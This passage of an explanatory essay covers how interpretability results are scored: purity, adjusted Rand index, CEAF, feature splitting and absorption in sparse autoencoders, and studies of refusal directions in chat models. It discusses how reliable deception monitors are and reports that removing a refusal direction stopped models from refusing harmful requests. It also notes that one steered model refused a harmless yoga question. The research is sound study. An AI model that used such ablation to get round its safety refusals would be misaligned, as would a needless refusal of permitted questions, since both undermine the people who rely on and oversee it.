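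Purity ignores recall, so it favours broad labels. Any cluster that passes as "plural noun" also passes as "noun", and the single label "word" would match every cluster. Merging labels therefore cannot reduce the number of matches. When Dalvi and colleagues merged the part-of-speech tags into nine coarse ones, the share of final-layer clusters that matched a tag rose from 30 to 50 percent. In ConceptX, a similar change raised the average for one BERT model from 13 to 42 percent. Both papers conclude that the models have learned coarser categories than the standard tags. That may be true, since some clusters contain several forms of the same kind of verb, but to tell how much of the rise reflects the model, one would need to know how much the same merger helps random clusters of the same sizes.

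Purity also favours small clusters. If 30 percent of all words are nouns, two random words are both nouns 9 percent of the time, and five are all nouns 0.2 percent of the time. Ten random words reach the 90 percent mark about once in 7,000 draws. A one-word cluster always passes. Sajjad and colleagues describe a two-word cluster of "good" and "great" that counts as a match for "adjective", and warn that many such clusters would produce "high but wrong alignment scores".

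The results therefore depend on the number of clusters, and no standard method gave a usable number. The elbow method looks for the point at which adding clusters stops making the groups much tighter. Sajjad and colleagues found no such point, and following the curve led to many clusters with fewer than five words. The silhouette coefficient was best at 10 clusters, which is far too few. They tried values from 200 to 1,600 and settled on 1,000 as a compromise, which they say may not be the best choice. Their results with 600 clusters showed similar trends across the layers, which supports their claims about which layers match which categories but gives less support for the exact percentages.

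A cluster can also be pure when it covers only part of a concept. Dalvi and colleagues asked annotators whether 187 clusters could each be joined with their nearest neighbour in the hierarchy to form a meaningful group, and 142 (76 percent) could. For instance, American rock bands and British rock bands would together make a cluster of rock bands. These splits aren't necessarily errors. BERT separated decimal numbers in percentages from those in sums of money, which is sensible even though both are numbers. Whether this splits a concept depends on which concept the researcher has in mind, but purity is the same either way.

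Later, *On the Transformation of Latent Space in Fine-Tuned NLP Models* (Durrani, Sajjad and colleagues, 2022) raised the threshold to 95 percent and ignored clusters with five or fewer different words. These changes deal with "good" and "great", but not with fragments or broad labels.

*Cross-Layer Discrete Concept Discovery for Interpreting Language Models* (Garg, Yu and colleagues, 2025) reported purity next to a baseline. The method assigns each word to one entry in a learned list of vectors, so the words assigned to an entry form a cluster. On film reviews, an average of 69.1 percent of the words in a cluster came from reviews with the same verdict, compared with a baseline of 50 percent for random assignment, because there are two verdicts. Including a baseline is better than reporting purity alone, but 50 percent is right only for large clusters. Five words drawn at random from balanced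 reviews have an expected purity of 69 percent, because purity always counts whichever verdict is more common in the cluster. Shuffling the labels and measuring purity again would give the correct baseline for any cluster size.

Garg and colleagues also found that removing the direction of the identified cluster lowered a classifier's accuracy by up to 93 percent. People who saw only a word cloud of the cluster could guess the model's verdict 78 percent of the time, compared with 54 percent for the older clustering method. *Vector Quantized Latent Concepts* (Yu, Garg and colleagues, 2026) also relied on removal and on language models as judges. Its method needed 2.5 gigabytes of memory for 500,000 words, while the older method needed 229 gigabytes for 200,000 and failed beyond that. Removal tests provide evidence that a model uses a direction, which purity can't. But a direction can affect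 a model's output even if its cluster covers only half of the concept, so these tests don't replace recall.

Checks of precision are still common. *Towards Spectroscopy* (2026) reports a check of 30 random members from each of twelve clusters. In seven clusters, more than 90 percent of the sampled members fitted the theme, and only one cluster fell below 75 percent. This is good evidence that the clusters contain little noise, but measuring how much of each theme they cover would require searching outside them.

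Choosing the number of clusters also remains difficult. *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (2026) describes a library of concepts built by clustering short text tags. Too few clusters grouped unrelated concepts together, and too many risked splitting related ones. The silhouette coefficient and the Davies–Bouldin index detected large changes in the number of clusters but couldn't reliably distinguish nearby values. The developers therefore added a language model to judge how coherent each cluster was, and started from 80,000 clusters. A coherence score favors small clusters, much as purity does. However, the developers later merged near-duplicate concepts, which can rejoin some that were split.

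### When nearly every input lacks the concept

Purity ignores everything outside a cluster. Accuracy has the opposite fault, because it gives full credit for every input that lacks the concept and leaves the unit inactive. The Rand index likewise gives full credit for every pair that is correctly kept apart, which is why the singletons in the ten-item example scored 0.844.

In a hypothetical example, a chatbot produces a million outputs, of which 100 are deceptive. One detector catches 90 of them but also wrongly flags 1 percent of the honest outputs, or 9,999. A second detector flags nothing.

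| Score | Working detector | Detector that never fires |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 99.0% | 99.99% |
| Recall | 90% | 0% |
| Precision | 0.9% | undefined |
| Balanced accuracy | 94.5% | 50% |
| F1 | 0.018 | 0 |

Accuracy ranks the detector that does nothing higher. Balanced accuracy, the average of the success rates on deceptive and honest outputs, corrects that ranking, but its value of 94.5 percent doesn't show that more than 99 of every 100 alarms are false. The AUROC of this yes-or-no detector is also 0.945.

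Precision is so low because it depends on how common the concept is. If a share $\pi$ of outputs is deceptive, the detector's recall is $r$ and its false alarm rate is $f$, then

$$\text{Precision} = \frac{r\pi}{r\pi + f(1-\pi)}.$$

On a test set with equal numbers of deceptive and honest outputs, the same detector would have a precision of 98.9 percent. A developer who relied on that figure would expect about one in 90 alarms to be false, but would get about 111 false alarms for each real one. For half the alarms to be real at 90 percent recall, the detector would have to flag only about 1 in 11,000 honest outputs. A test with a few hundred honest examples can't measure a rate that low.

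The label tests fit the same pattern. Oikarinen and colleagues traced most of the failures to rare concepts. When they doubled the number of inputs labeled as containing the concept, accuracy fell by 0.1 if 1 input in 10 contained it, but by only 0.0001 if 1 in 10,000 did. F1 fell by a third in both cases. Rare concepts are a particular concern for sparse autoencoders, because their training encourages latents to be rarely active.

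### Correcting for chance

Another way to remove unearned credit is to subtract the score that a random response would get. The adjusted Rand index (ARI) does this for pairs. It compares a response with random groupings that have the same cluster sizes. If $C_K$ and $C_S$ are again the sets of links in the key and the response, and $M$ is the total number of pairs, then random groupings share

$$E = \frac{|C_K|\,|C_S|}{M}$$

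links with the key on average, and

$$\text{ARI} = \frac{|C_K \cap C_S| - E}{\tfrac{1}{2}\left(|C_K| + |C_S|\right) - E}.$$

A perfect response gets 1, and a random one gets 0 on average. For the ten-item example, the results are:

| Response | Rand index | ARI |
|---|---|---|
| All singletons | 0.844 | 0 |
| One cluster | 0.156 | 0 |
| Split | 0.911 | 0.559 |
| Merge | 0.822 | 0.538 |

Both empty strategies now get exactly 0. BLANC still gave the singletons 0.458.

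Adjusted mutual information applies the same correction to a different measure. Mutual information measures how much an item's response cluster reveals about its key cluster. It is highest when every item has its own response cluster, since the cluster then identifies the item. The singletons in the example still score 0.82 after a common normalisation, which divides by the average entropy of the two groupings. But every random arrangement of singletons gives the same mutual information, so the adjusted score is 0.

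Interpretability research already uses chance correction. *Math Reasoning in LLMs is Organized by Approach, Not Topic* (2026) reports both purity and ARI for clusters of activations from models solving mathematical problems. At a purity threshold of 70 percent, 36.9 percent of the clusters matched a topic, and the ARI was 0.10. For clusters based on the words of the same solutions, the figures were 81.8 percent and 0.38, so the activations followed the topics less closely than the text did.

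The text clusters also show why the two scores should be read together. The match rate of 81.8 percent suggests that the clusters nearly reproduce the topics, but the ARI of 0.38 means that the pairings agree only moderately, as one would expect if many clean clusters each cover a small part of a topic. Clusters that are finer than the key can lower the ARI and may still be meaningful. In this study, two judges found a coherent approach to the problems in 82 and 77 percent of 225 clusters.

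Correcting for chance also leaves a weak test, which a unit that responds only to the word "poison" would easily pass. The text clusters are a harder comparison because they show how high a score the words alone can achieve.

### Weighting concepts by size or harm

A study of many concepts has to combine its results, and the way it weights them can hide a failure on one concept. In coreference, large clusters dominate the B-cubed score, while entity-based CEAF weights all clusters equally. In the news commentary that Moosavi and Strube used, the American administration has eight mentions, but a system that misses it loses as much under entity-based CEAF as a system that misses a cluster of two.

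Neither weighting concepts by size nor weighting them equally is an obvious choice for a safety monitor. Suppose a monitor for three concepts finds 99 percent of 100,000 polite outputs, 95 percent of 10,000 outputs in French and 10 percent of 100 deceptive outputs. Its average recall is 98.6 percent if weighted by number of outputs, and 68 percent if the three concepts are weighted equally. If missing a deceptive output is 1,000 times as bad as missing one of the others, the weighted recall is 56 percent, and if it is 10,000 times as bad, 19 percent. These last two figures come closest to what a developer cares about, but they depend on how much worse it is to miss a deceptive output, which nobody can measure precisely. A study should therefore report the recall for deception separately, whatever average it also reports.

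Harm also affects how to judge a single detector. Accuracy gives a missed lie and a false alarm equal weight, which is why the detector that never fired scored higher. The working detector prevented 90 misses but raised 9,999 false alarms, so it is worth using if a missed lie does more than about 111 times as much harm as a false alarm. That could easily be true if an alarm only triggers a second automatic check, but it is much less likely if each alarm blocks a user.

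## What if one concept is spread over several features?

The tests so far have compared one unit with one concept. But a dictionary might cover deception with three latents, each active on a different kind of lie. A developer could still catch every lie by raising an alarm whenever any of the three is active. Whether this improves the dictionary's score depends on how the scoring method pairs latents with concepts.

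### One partner for each cluster

CEAF matches each key cluster with at most one response cluster. In an example from Moosavi and Strube, one response contains only four of the eight mentions of the American administration, while another contains all eight but splits them into two groups. Because of the matching rule, entity-based CEAF scores the incomplete response higher. Mention-based CEAF does too. Both responses have a recall of 4/8, but precision is 1 for the incomplete response and 4/8 for the complete one, so their F1 scores are 66.7 and 50.0.

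MUC (92.3 against 60.0), B-cubed (66.7 against 40.0) and BLANC (60.0 against 32.3) all give the complete response a higher score, because they add up the correct parts of different groups. The rule that prevents one huge cluster from receiving credit several times also prevents several small clusters from sharing the credit for one entity.

### Feature splitting

Bricken and colleagues noticed in 2023 that one latent in a small dictionary can correspond to several narrower latents in a larger one, which researchers call feature splitting. In *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis*, Leask, Bussmann and colleagues (2025) recount one of the first examples. A small dictionary had one latent for base64, a code that writes data as letters and digits. A larger dictionary had three instead: one for letters, one for digits and one for base64 that encodes ordinary text.

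In *A is for Absorption*, Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues (2024) studied splitting with a concept whose key nobody disputes, the first letter of a word. They prompted Gemma 2 2B to name the first letters of words and examined its activations with Gemma Scope, a public collection of SAEs. In one of these SAEs, one latent was active on tokens starting with a lowercase "l" and another on tokens starting with a capital "L".

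To detect when a concept is split over several latents, Chanin and colleagues trained probes that could use only a few latents. If one more latent raised the probe's F1 by more than 0.03, they counted a split. The second latent made a clear difference for the letter L but hardly any for N. They don't consider this kind of splitting a problem in itself, because a researcher can easily find both latents, and some tasks may call for two latents and others for one.

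### Feature absorption

They were more worried about a latent in another SAE that seemed to stand for "starts with S". Its F1 was 0.81, and it was active on most words that start with S, but not on "short". Information about the first letter was available, since the model could spell "short" and an ordinary probe classified it correctly. The latent active instead was one for "short" and variants such as "SHORT".

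Chanin and colleagues then switched off individual latents and measured how much the model's preference for the correct letter fell. On "short", switching off the latent for that word had by far the largest effect. Its direction had a cosine similarity of only 0.12 with the probe's "starts with S" direction, about a fifth of the main latent's. But it was about five times as active as the main latent usually was, so it contributed a similar amount along that direction. After they removed the "starts with S" component from the latent, switching the latent off no longer had a significant effect. The latent for "short" was therefore also supplying the information that the word starts with S.

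This is called feature absorption, and it happens because training rewards an SAE for using few active latents. Since "short" always starts with S, the SAE can encode both the word and its first letter in one latent and leave the general "starts with S" latent inactive. The reconstruction is just as good with one active latent instead of two.

Chanin and colleagues isolated absorption in a small simulation with four features and an SAE with four latents. When the features occurred independently, the SAE recovered all of them perfectly. They then changed the data so that feature 1 occurred only together with feature 0. The latent for feature 0 became inactive whenever feature 1 was present, and the latent for feature 1 pointed along the sum of the two features. So absorption can occur even if every feature is a direction and the SAE has exactly one latent per feature.

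On real models, they measured

$$\text{absorption rate} = \frac{\text{tokens on which another latent has absorbed the letter}}{\text{tokens that the probe correctly identifies}}.$$

A token counts in the numerator if all the first-letter latents are inactive on it and another latent, whose direction partly agrees with the probe's, has by far the largest effect on the answer. Every SAE tested, including those for Llama and Qwen models, showed some absorption, and wider and sparser SAEs showed more. The true rate is probably higher, because the measure leaves out cases in which several latents jointly produce the effect or the main latent is only weakly active.

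Spelling is an extreme case, since each word has one fixed first letter. A latent for deception could similarly fail to fire on one kind of lie when a more specific latent covers it. Chanin and colleagues warn of this, but their experiments tested only first letters.

### Is there a right set of units?

If some dictionary size gave the model's true features, researchers could treat any further splitting as a mistake. Leask and colleagues looked for such a set of features, which they call canonical. Its units would have to be unique, complete and atomic (not made of smaller units). The team compared eight SAEs for GPT-2 Small, with 768 to 98,304 latents, and two for Gemma 2 2B.

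To test completeness, they inserted latents from a larger SAE into a smaller one. If the reconstruction got better, the latent carried information that the smaller SAE lacked. If it got worse, the smaller SAE already had that information, and the reconstruction now included it twice. They found both kinds of latent. The SAE with 1,536 latents had one for the phrase "make sure", and nothing in the SAE with 768 latents resembled it. Smaller SAEs therefore miss some features altogether and describe others coarsely.

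Researchers tested whether latents are atomic by training a second SAE on the decoder directions of an SAE with 49,152 latents, so that it had to express each direction as a sum of about four simpler ones. A latent for Albert Einstein broke down into directions for scientists, famous people, astronomy, Germany, electricity and words that start with a capital E. The last is what one would expect if the Einstein latent had absorbed a first-letter feature. When a language model read descriptions of a latent's parts and chose among five candidate latents, it picked the right one 73 percent of the time, compared with 20 percent for guessing. But the parts explained only 55 percent of the variance in the directions, so a latent may also contain something that its parts don't.

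Larger dictionaries combine features as well as dividing them. Suppose a model represents three colours and three shapes. Six latents are enough to describe any coloured shape, but two have to be active at once. With nine latents, one for each combination, only one has to be active, such as "blue square". Training for sparsity favours the nine, although the six are simpler. Blue squares are both blue things and squares, so a latent in a large dictionary doesn't always belong under just one latent in a small one.

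Leask and colleagues conclude that researchers should try SAEs of several sizes and choose the one that suits their task. They leave open whether another method could find a canonical set of features. In coreference terms, two SAEs of different sizes are like two annotators who follow different guidelines, with no official key to score either against.

### Matching latents to known features

Artificial activations can provide a key because the features that generate them are known. In *SynthSAEBench*, Chanin and Garriga-Alonso (2026) generated activations in a 768-dimensional space from 16,384 features, many of which form hierarchies, such as "golden retriever", "dog" and "animal". They trained SAEs with 4,096 latents on these activations and scored the SAEs in two ways.

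The mean correlation coefficient (MCC) pairs latents and features one to one. Like CEAF, it uses the Kuhn–Munkres algorithm to find the pairing with the highest total similarity, here cosine similarity, and it reports the average over the pairs. The F1 score instead uses best match, which compares each latent with the feature closest to it in direction, so several latents may match the same feature. A separate uniqueness score divides the number of different features matched by the number of latents.

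Best match can also start from the features, as when Korznikov and colleagues counted a feature as recovered if any latent came close enough to it. The same latent can then match several features. Matching in this direction can hide surplus latents, whereas starting from the latents can hide features that no latent covers.

An invented example shows how much the choice matters. A test set contains 90 lies. Three latents are each active on a different 30 of them and on nothing else, so each has a precision of 1, a recall of 1/3 and an F1 of 0.5. A second dictionary contains only one of the three latents. Scored for this concept alone, the two dictionaries get:

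| Test | All three latents | One of the three |
|---|---|---|
| One-to-one, as in mention-based CEAF | 0.33 | 0.50 |
| One-to-one, as in entity-based CEAF | 0.25 | 0.50 |
| Best match, mean F1 of the latents | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Probe on one latent, F1 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Probe on up to three latents, F1 | 1.00 | 0.50 |

One-to-one matching gives the higher score to the dictionary that misses 60 lies, just as CEAF gives the higher score to the response that finds half of the mentions of the American administration. Best match gives both dictionaries the same score. Only the probe on three latents shows that the first dictionary covers the whole concept, and the researcher must also report the result for one latent to show that the concept is split. Uniqueness is 1/3 for the three latents, but it would also be 1/3 for three copies of a single latent that caught every lie.

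A probe on a few latents helps less with absorption. Suppose one latent is active on 60 of the 90 lies, and each of the other 30 activates a different specific latent. The probe's F1 is 0.80 with one latent and 0.82 with three. Each added latent raises F1 by less than 0.01, well below the 0.03 that Chanin and colleagues require for a split.

MCC can miss absorption for a different reason. It compares directions and ignores when a latent is active. In the simulation with four features, the latent for feature 0 had the right direction, so its similarity would be 1. But the latent was inactive whenever feature 1 was present. Feature 0 occurred in 25 percent of the data and feature 1 in 5 percent, always together with feature 0, so the latent missed a fifth of feature 0's occurrences.

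On the artificial benchmark, the best SAEs reached a mean F1 of about 0.88. Ordinary probes for the 4,096 most common features averaged 0.974, so the activations contained enough information to do better. *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?* (Chanin, 2026) later gave probes up to 16 latents from each of 35 SAEs trained on the same benchmark. The probes detected single common features with more than 99 percent accuracy on almost every SAE, although MCC ranged from 0.56 to 0.79. As in the example, a probe that can combine latents may do equally well on dictionaries that differ widely in how closely single latents match single features.

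### Do separate training runs agree?

Real models have no such key, but researchers can retrain an SAE and check whether the same latents return. Chanin reports that Paulo and Belrose (2025) found that SAEs trained with different random seeds (the numbers that determine their starting weights) shared only about 30 percent of their latents.

Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026) got a higher figure in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*. They trained 96 SAEs on one layer of GPT-2, using the same data in the same order but different seeds. They counted a latent as reappearing in another run if that run had a latent with a cosine similarity of at least 0.7 to it. On average, latents reappeared in about 75 percent of the other runs. About 52 percent of the latents were stable, meaning they reappeared in at least 95 percent of runs, and about 10 percent were unstable, reappearing in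 at most 5 percent.

This best-match rule could be too generous. A "blue square" latent halfway between "blue" and "square" would have a similarity of 0.71 with each, so both would count as reappearing in a dictionary that contained neither. This was evidently rare, because one-to-one matching gave almost the same set of matched latents (IoU 0.978). The one-to-one rule alone therefore probably doesn't explain why Paulo and Belrose found so much less agreement. They also compared encoders, which is a stricter test, and the type of SAE matters too. With an older type, Gerasimov and colleagues found that 81 percent of latents were stable and 0.3 percent unstable, but the SAE explained 83 percent of the variance instead of 89.

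The unstable latents mostly responded to details of spelling and punctuation. The word "substring" appeared in 39 percent of their descriptions, compared with 11 percent for stable latents. Removing them also damaged the reconstruction and the model's predictions less than removing stable latents did, even when the researchers removed four times as many unstable latents to compensate for their lower activity.

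But the unstable latents of one run, taken together, covered nearly the same region of the activation space as those of another, so they weren't just noise. Gerasimov and colleagues reproduced this with 100 artificial features, 20 of which lay in a single plane. SAEs found the plane every time but divided it differently each time, so latents for those 20 features reappeared in only about a quarter of runs, while latents for the other 80 nearly always did. If a concept occupies such a region, a claim about the whole group of latents may replicate even when a claim about a single latent doesn't. The simulation doesn't prove that every unstable latent in a real model arises this way.

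Testing for reproducibility also reveals a failure that automated interpretability scores do not detect. When Gerasimov and colleagues repeated the procedure on a GPT-2 with random weights, few latents were stable, but descriptions of the latents could still get high scores.

Two dictionaries can also perform similarly while sharing few latents. Ghosh, Mathai and colleagues (2026) compared SAEs trained on small amounts of data with a reference SAE trained on 500 million tokens in *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders*. They matched latents one-to-one, once by encoder and once by decoder, and counted a latent as shared if both matchings gave it the same partner and both similarities exceeded 0.7. For one type of SAE on Gemma 2 2B, the shared portion was 2.2 percent after 5 million tokens, 16.9 percent after 25 million and 28.9 percent after 50 million. Yet the SAEs trained on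 less data were close to the reference in how well they preserved the model's predictions and how well a single latent could detect a given concept.

The overlap might be even lower between fully independent runs. In two of the three matched pairs that Ghosh and colleagues give as examples, the latents have the same number in both dictionaries, which suggests that the SAEs started from the same random weights. One-to-one matching also needs a threshold, because the algorithm assigns every latent a partner, however poor the fit. One of the pairs joins a latent for the word "average" to one for mathematical formatting.

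Agreement between runs doesn't prove that a latent is right. Absorption lowers the SAE training loss, so separate runs could easily reproduce the same gaps.

### Latents that switch off when the wording changes

A latent can also miss its concept because of how the SAE limits the number of active latents. *Active Budget Can Kill Sensitivity* (Huang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) studied TopK SAEs for GPT-2, which keep only the $k$ highest-scoring latents on each input. It checked whether latents active on a text stayed active on a paraphrase. This is a narrower version of the test in *Measuring Sparse Autoencoder Feature Sensitivity*, which used new text on a similar theme.

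The share of rare latents (those active on 0.5 to 5 percent of inputs) that stayed active fell from 64.5 percent with $k = 32$ to 59.1 percent with $k = 64$ and 49.7 percent with $k = 128$. Dictionary size made little difference, with averages between 57.0 and 58.9 percent. Reconstruction improved as $k$ grew, so a researcher who looked only at reconstruction would have chosen the SAE whose rare latents were least reliable.

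The problem arises at the cutoff, where a small change in the scores can push a latent out of the top $k$ even though the text means the same. Latents closest to the cutoff switched off 94.1 percent of the time, compared with 0.6 percent for those farthest above it. Huang and colleagues then trained SAEs to keep the original latents ranked above their closest competitors on the paraphrase. This raised the share of rare latents that stayed active by 8.8 percentage points, with little effect on reconstruction.

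A latent for a particular word should switch off when the paraphrase drops that word, so the figures are not error rates. The latents that Gerasimov and colleagues found to be unstable were also rarer than the stable ones and more often about wording.

Absorption is more common when few latents are active, but when many are active, rare latents are less reliable under paraphrase, probably because a larger $k$ lets in more latents that barely qualify. This contrast suggests that no single setting of $k$ will fix both problems, though it still needs a direct test because the two studies used different models and SAEs.

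### Error or finer description?

Zhang and Wang (2026), in *Rethinking SAE Evaluation*, argue that splitting is an error. They want latents to serve as the basic units of an explanation, ideally with one concept per latent and one latent per concept. If a dictionary has more latents than the layer has concepts, the extra latents either go unused or duplicate others. When researchers explain an output by listing the latents that contributed most to it, a concept divided among five latents can look less important than it is. In tests of hundreds of SAEs, the latents that accounted for the largest share of activation tended to be more redundant and harder to interpret than the rest.

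Splitting can be defended as a finer description because the right level of detail depends on the question. A study of spelling needs "starts with L", while a study of capitalisation needs "l" and "L" separately. Zhang and Wang partly accept this, since they require a latent to stand for one concept within a set "fixed at a stated explanatory granularity". They also measure redundancy by looking for latents with nearly identical directions. This finds copies, but it could miss two latents for different kinds of lie, because their directions may be quite different.

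So the two sides disagree less than they seem to. Copies are redundant at any level of detail, and narrower latents are an error only if the researcher has claimed that one of them covers the whole concept. Absorption is harder to defend, because the description "starts with S" is wrong for a latent that is inactive on "short", and "words that start with S except 'short'" is not a natural category at any level of detail.

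The scores in the table would be the same whether the three lying latents stood for lies about prices, about sources and about the chatbot's own actions, or divided the 90 lies at random. To find out which, a researcher could describe the three groups of lies and test whether someone who reads the descriptions can predict which latent will be active on a new lie. If nobody can, or if the boundaries between the groups move when the SAE is retrained with another seed, the boundaries probably come from the SAE's training.

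Interventions could show whether the model makes the distinction. If switching off the latent for lies about prices changes what the model does about prices but not how it describes its own actions, that supports the finer description. If all three latents have the same effects on every task, the model probably doesn't distinguish between them. The researcher should also look for lies that a probe detects while all three latents are inactive. Such lies would show that the three together miss part of the concept, even if each has a sensible description.

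## Are refusal and deception each one concept inside a model?

Researchers have run interventions of this kind on refusal, which is easy to recognise in a model's output. In *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*, Arditi, Obeso and colleagues (2024) studied 13 open chat models with up to 72 billion parameters. In each model, they compared the average activations on harmful and harmless instructions and found a single direction that controlled refusal. Removing it stopped the models from refusing most harmful requests, and adding it made them refuse harmless ones. One model declined to list the benefits of yoga because the information "can be dangerous and potentially harmful".

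This is good evidence that the models use the direction, but it is less certain what the direction represents. Arditi and colleagues say it could stand for "harm" or "danger", or have no simple meaning. They also tested only refusals of harmful requests. A chatbot may also decline to say what it ate for breakfast, because it doesn't eat, or ask for clarification when half the question is missing. If a different direction controls those responses, the label "refusal" is too broad.

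### Eleven kinds of refusal

Joad, Hawasly and colleagues (2026), in *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models*, compared 11 categories of prompts from four datasets. Six categories involve safety or content policy, such as hate speech, help with crimes and unqualified professional advice. Two contain prompts that ask for something the model can't do or treat it as a person, and two contain prompts that are incomplete or have no definite answer. The last contains prompts from XSTest that use alarming words. For each category, they calculated the difference between the model's average activations on 32 prompts it should decline and on 32 ordinary prompts.

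In Gemma 2 9B, directions from different categories mostly had cosine similarities of 0.4 to 0.6, and some pairs were close to 0. Directions from different samples of the same category averaged 0.956 or more. The hate speech category had only 50 prompts, so some of its samples must have overlapped, but categories with hundreds or thousands of prompts gave similar results. When Joad and colleagues clustered the directions, the silhouette coefficient was highest with two groups, the seven categories related to safety and the other four. The directions could differ partly because of subject matter, since a direction calculated this way includes anything that sets the declined prompts apart from the ordinary ones. The cosines alone can't exclude this possibility, so Joad and colleagues examine it separately.

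The behavioural test gave a different count. The test set had 100 harmful and 100 harmless prompts, and the unsteered model refused half of each. With strong steering, Gemma refused 92 to 100 percent of the harmful prompts and 93 to 100 percent of the harmless ones, whichever of the 11 directions Joad and colleagues used. They conclude that the directions act as one control knob. One exception was the direction for incomplete requests on Qwen 7B, which left both rates near 50 percent.

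A model that refuses everything looks the same whichever direction caused it, so weaker steering is more informative. At about a third of the full strength, Gemma refused 38 to 40 percent of harmless prompts under the four directions unrelated to safety and 56 to 82 percent under the other seven. These are the same two groups that the clustering found. (The rates at the weakest setting were 20 to 29 percent, which is hard to square with a starting point of 50, so the differences between directions are more trustworthy than the levels.)

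That gap doesn't have to mean that there are two knobs. Suppose each category's direction $r_i$ mixes a shared direction $s$ with a part $u_i$ of its own:

$$r_i = c\,s + \sqrt{1-c^2}\;u_i,$$

where all the vectors have length 1, and $s$ and the various $u_i$ are at right angles to one another. The cosine between any two categories is then $c^2$. A typical cosine of 0.5 gives $c \approx 0.71$, so steering along any category's direction pushes the activations along $s$ about 71 percent as hard as steering along $s$ itself. Directions that look quite different can therefore have nearly the same effect, and the safety directions would have a stronger effect if they contained more of $s$.

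The same picture predicts what should happen when researchers remove a direction. Removing one $r_i$ from an activation that lies along $s$ takes away only half of it. An average of all 11 directions, in which the separate parts mostly cancel, has a cosine of about 0.96 with $s$, and removing it takes away 92 percent. Joad and colleagues found a similar contrast when they counted how many previously refused prompts a model no longer refused:

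| Direction removed | Gemma 2 9B | Llama 3 8B | Qwen 7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| From one category | 0–14.1% | 14.1–39.1% | 0.9–73.5% |
| From a mixture of all 11 | 81.1% | 69.5% | 87.1% |

The mixed direction is good evidence for a large shared component. The single-category results are less stable. Joad and colleagues report that removing a safety direction eliminated most safety refusals and left refusal rates of 30 to 50 percent in the other four categories. But on the pool of prompts used for the table, removing the main safety direction affected only 1.8 percent of Gemma's refusals. The result evidently depends heavily on how one builds the direction and the test set.

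The overlap among SAE latents also suggests a shared core. For each of 11 categories, Joad and colleagues ranked Gemma's latents by how much more often they were active on refused harmful prompts than on answered harmless ones. Between 878 and 893 of the top 1,000 latents, depending on the layer, were the same in all 11 categories. However, steering worked best with about ten latents, so the lower ranks may include many that hardly distinguish the two kinds of prompt, and overlap among those is weak evidence of a shared core.

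### Whether a model refuses, and how

A refusal rate doesn't distinguish between kinds of refusal. When a model was asked how to steal money from an old lady and steered along the direction for unsupported requests, it refused on the grounds that it was "just a text-based AI" without a body. With the direction from a general safety dataset, it refused on the grounds that stealing is illegal and immoral. On Gemma, the most common kind of refusal cited safety or ethics for seven of the eleven directions, the model's limits for three, and an unclear request for one. These results come from 25 prompts per direction.

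Khindkar and Povarova (2026), in *Refusal Register is Causally Steerable*, show that whether a model still refuses after some of its latents are switched off can also depend on the category of request. They compared harmful requests with questions about the model itself, such as "What is your system prompt?" Gemma 2 9B always refused both. After they switched off the 250 latents most associated with harmful requests, it refused 55 percent of harmful requests and still refused all the questions about itself. After they instead switched off the 250 latents associated with those questions, it refused 35 percent of them and 95 percent of the harmful requests.

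Those figures are weak evidence for two mechanisms, because each rests on only 10 to 20 prompts and the second intervention mostly changed the wording. Many of Gemma's formal refusals became evasive answers, and a language model judge found little change in how much Gemma disclosed. In another test, Khindkar and Povarova added the direction for harmful requests to the questions about Gemma. Gemma kept refusing, but its use of words such as "harmful" and "illegal" rose from 2.55 to 10.37 per 100 tokens. Adding random directions of the same size gave rates of 1.13 to 2.16.

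So the number of refusal concepts depends on the criterion:

| Criterion | Result | Apparent number |
|---|---|---|
| Cosine between categories | Mostly 0.4–0.6 | Several |
| Clustering of the directions | Safety and other reasons | 2 |
| Refusal rate under strong steering | Nearly everything refused | 1 |
| Typical wording under steering, Gemma | Safety, limits, unclear request | 3 |
| Removal of a mixed direction | Most refusals disappear | 1, mostly |

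Adding a direction will tend to give a lower count than removing one. Adding any direction that contains enough of a shared component can trigger a refusal. When researchers remove a direction, the model still refuses if anything else in it is sufficient to produce the refusal.

Counting directions is a poor way to count concepts. In *The Geometry of Refusal in Large Language Models*, Wollschläger, Elstner and colleagues (2025) found cones of directions in which every direction controls refusal. A cone contains infinitely many directions, but they call it a concept cone because all of them correspond to the same concept. They also found that two directions at right angles can still interfere with each other, since removing one can change how much of the other appears in later layers. Even when they required that directions not affect each other in this way, they found more than one that controlled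 refusal. This suggests that refusal has several mechanisms, which does not imply that it is several concepts.

### Telling harm from refusal

Arditi and colleagues' models refused nearly all the harmful instructions and answered nearly all the harmless ones, so their direction could represent either harm or refusal. *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately* (Zhao, Huang and colleagues, 2025) used the exceptions to separate the two. Harmful requests that the model accepted tended to resemble other harmful requests at the last token of the request, but to resemble other accepted requests at the last token before the reply. Harmless requests that the model refused resembled other harmless requests at the first position and other refused requests at the second.

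Steering along either the harmfulness direction or the refusal direction made models refuse harmless requests, so refusal rates alone can't distinguish the two. Zhao and colleagues therefore added a question after each harmless request, asking whether it could cause harm, and told the model to answer "Certainly" or "No". Steering along the harmfulness direction changed the answer from "No" to "Certainly". A push toward refusal can't explain that change, because "No" is the refusing answer in this test.

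Steering along the refusal direction usually left the answer at "No". Zhao and colleagues take this to mean that the model's judgment of harm hadn't changed, but a push toward refusal would also produce "No". A reader of their forum post, also titled *LLMs encode harmfulness and refusal separately*, asked what would happen without the forced choice. According to the reply, the model sometimes ignored the question and declined to answer, and sometimes still gave an answer similar to "No". The test is therefore better evidence about the harmfulness direction than about the refusal direction.

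Later studies also find two directions, but how far apart they are varies. *Refusal Reads Only a Slice of What the Model Knows* (2026) reports a cosine of 0.16 between them in GPT-OSS, an open reasoning model. *Decided Upstream, Written Late* (2026) studied a multilingual model and found cosines of at most 0.10 between the harm direction and the change in activations that accompanies a refusal. *HARC* (2026) found the two directions tightly coupled in the middle layers of Llama 3.1 8B and furthest apart in the late layers, so a researcher who looked only at the middle layers might have counted one concept.

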